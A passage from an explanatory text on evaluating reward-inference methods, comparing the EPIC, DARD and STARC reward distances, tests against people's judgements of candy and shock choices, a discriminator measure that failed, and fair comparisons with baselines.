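Learning from comparisons looks slightly better under EPIC, but learning from ratings looks better under DARD, and the policies' scores agree with DARD. Neither distance shows how much the behaviour differs. One robot scores less than half as much as the other, which would be hard to guess from 0.050 and 0.064 alone.

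Wulfe and colleagues also found that small random errors in the learned reward can dominate DARD's comparison when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as they do when a robot takes tiny steps towards a goal. DARD also assumes that actions will have the same effects when the robot is in use.

Measures of weights and measures of behaviour can disagree too. Chan and colleagues inferred their simulated driver's rewards with a method that gives a single estimate. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to her true weights, and the robot's normalised return was 0.939. At five steps, the cosine similarity fell to 0.940 but the return rose to 0.981, a small increase that may come from the robot's approximate planning. At seven steps, the cosine similarity fell to 0.350 while the return was still 0.856, so on this stretch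 of road a badly wrong set of weights reduced the robot's return fairly little.

### STARC and the choice of surroundings

The STARC distance, which Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2023, ignores harmless shifts of reward among an action's possible results as well as potential shaping. It finds the smallest reward that differs from R only in these ways, measured by the square root of the sum of squares, and rescales it to length one. If s(R) is the result, then

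STARC distance = ½‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

For the cyclist's single choice among three routes, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward from each route's reward. Her rewards of −1, −2 and −3 become 1, 0 and −1, and rescaling gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Feature averaging gave the routes rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which become −0.71, 0 and 0.71 after the same steps. The distance between the two sets of rewards is 1, the largest possible. If a robot knew she disliked the third route but thought she was indifferent between the other two, the distance between its inferred rewards and hers would be 0.26.

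Skalse and Abate recommend STARC because it has two properties that they say EPIC and DARD lack. If the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is small, the robot can't lose much true reward, relative to the range possible, by switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high. If the distance is large, at least one such switch would lose a lot. They add that any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

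One objection to EPIC is that shifting reward among an action's possible results can bring the EPIC distance between two rewards arbitrarily close to 1, even though both rank all policies in the same order. For example, on the slippery grid from the section on small errors, STARC treats the two people's rewards as equivalent, but EPIC doesn't.

Whether this is a flaw in EPIC depends on where the robot will work. The difference is harmless as long as the robot stays on the slippery grid. But if it moves to dry ground, the two people want opposite things, and a STARC distance calculated for the slippery grid does not reflect this. Gleave and colleagues had a reason to count the difference, because they wanted a measure that would hold when the effects of actions change.

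*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also treats ignoring potential shaping as crucial for comparing rewards directly. But all of these distances need a true reward to compare with. For real people, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning rewards by several methods and checking which results are close together, since a reward that many methods agree on is more likely to be correct. This would help with errors peculiar to one method, but not with a shared assumption. Several methods that all assume noisy rationality could agree that the gym member enjoys paying her fee.

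### Tests against people's judgements

Reward inference methods can also be tested against what other people infer from the same behaviour. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing somebody's choice among bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained a particular target candy. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked the target.

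Someone who chooses the target candy alone over a bag of four others gives strong evidence of liking the target. The evidence is weak if they choose a bag of four that includes the target over a single candy, since nearly everyone would take four candies over one.

The inverse decision-making model assumes that people choose by the noisy rule and probably like most candy. After each choice, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate how much the person likes the target. After Jern and colleagues excluded two outliers, the model's ordering of the cards differed from the students' average ordering by 2.3 places per card.

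Two simpler models did worse. One ranked choices by how surprising they were and was off by 7.0 places. The other ranked them by how likely they would be if the target were the person's favourite and was off by 17.8 places. This second model counts a forced choice as strong evidence of preference, because someone offered only one bag is certain to take it.

Jern and colleagues also tried to predict the rankings from surface features of the cards, such as the number of candies chosen and the number of bags turned down. For most students, a feature-based model needed at least four features to match the accuracy of inverse decision-making. For 14 students, even a weighted sum of all ten features didn't match it. This is good evidence that people take the rejected options into account much as the noisy choice model does.

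The results were less clear when the researchers replaced candies with electric shocks. They asked 42 other students how strongly each choice suggested that the person found a shock at one place on the body relatively tolerable. After excluding three outliers, they sorted 29 students into four groups, and the remaining ten didn't fit into any group. Versions of inverse decision-making fitted two of the groups best, with 20 students between them, and feature-based models fitted the other two best.

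The question about shocks may simply have been harder. But if people disagree about how to infer dislikes, their judgements are a poor standard for testing the dislikes that simple methods tend to get wrong. A model and an observer can also agree and both be wrong, as with Evans and colleagues' diner.

### A measure that failed its own test

No true reward exists for the balancing and leaping cheetahs, so Lindner and colleagues scored the learned policies by training a small neural network, called a discriminator, to tell pieces of the original skill from pieces of a learned policy's behaviour, each five observations long. If the network learned slowly, the two must be hard to tell apart, so the learned policy should be a good copy.

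The discriminator learned at a similar speed for all the policies, even when averaged over ten runs. In the videos, the policies from averaging and Waypoints looked nothing like the original skills, but the discriminator's results did not reflect this. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the discriminator was not a good measure. By this measure, Deep RLSP would have ranked first for balancing. For leaping, GAIL would have ranked first with 1 or 50 observed states, and Deep RLSP with 10.

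They don't explain the failure. One possible explanation is that a discriminator can use any consistent difference, however unimportant. A cheetah that balances well but holds one joint at a slightly different angle may be as easy to recognise as one that falls over.

The videos revealed the problem because they included cases with an obvious right answer. Researchers can include such cases when testing any measure. Gleave and colleagues checked that EPIC gave a distance of almost zero between pairs of rewards they knew to be equivalent, and they saw where it could fail by testing it on the reward with the false goal behind the wall.

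Researchers can also test inference methods on small diagnostic tasks. Shah and colleagues built a suite of five gridworlds, each of which tests one kind of inference. The far-away vase gridworld tests whether a method refrains from drawing a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. DERAIL, a suite from 2020, is a larger collection of simple diagnostic tasks. When a method fails on a simple task, researchers have fewer possible causes to consider than when it fails to make a simulated cheetah run. But success on these tasks doesn't show that a method will work in larger environments.

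### Fair comparisons with a baseline

A new method can beat a baseline for reasons unrelated to how well it infers rewards, such as having more information. Deep RLSP and averaging used the same observed states and learned features, but Deep RLSP also used 1,000 random runs to train its inverse dynamics model. If two such methods earn the same score, the simpler one reached it with less information.

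How the features are coded can also decide the result, as it did when averaging ignored the vase because the feature counted broken vases. Researchers can check for this by running every method twice, once counting broken vases and once counting intact ones. If only the baseline's result changes, the baseline has a real weakness, but a programmer might fix it by redefining a feature.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Lindner and colleagues list several variants of Deep RLSP that they tried and dropped because they did not improve the results. This is a normal part of developing a method, and reporting it is good practice, but a baseline that nobody tries to improve doesn't benefit from the same experimentation. A fair effort to tune averaging might include centring and rescaling the features against random behaviour.

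The number of runs matters most when results vary a lot. With three runs, as in Lindner and colleagues' tests, a 95% confidence interval for normally distributed results extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean. Deep RLSP averaged 4,591 on running forwards from one observed state, with an interval from about −4,300 to 13,500. If the averages and the variation stayed the same, the difference between Deep RLSP and averaging on this task would become statistically significant with about 50 runs of each method.

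Finally, a single score may not show whether a method got the signs or the sizes of the weights wrong. Suppose a driver's true weights are 3 for fast roads and −0.2 for tolls. One method infers 3 and +0.2, and another infers 3 and −1. Their cosine similarities to the true weights are 0.99 and 0.97, so the first method scores higher even though it wrongly infers that the driver likes tolls.

Which error does more harm depends on the roads. When two routes are equally fast, the first robot pays an unnecessary toll and the second avoids it. When the only fast route has four tolls, the first robot correctly takes it, while the second takes the slow free route and loses 2.2. Reporting the share of correct signs separately from the errors in the ratios lets readers judge which mistake would matter where they plan to use the robot.
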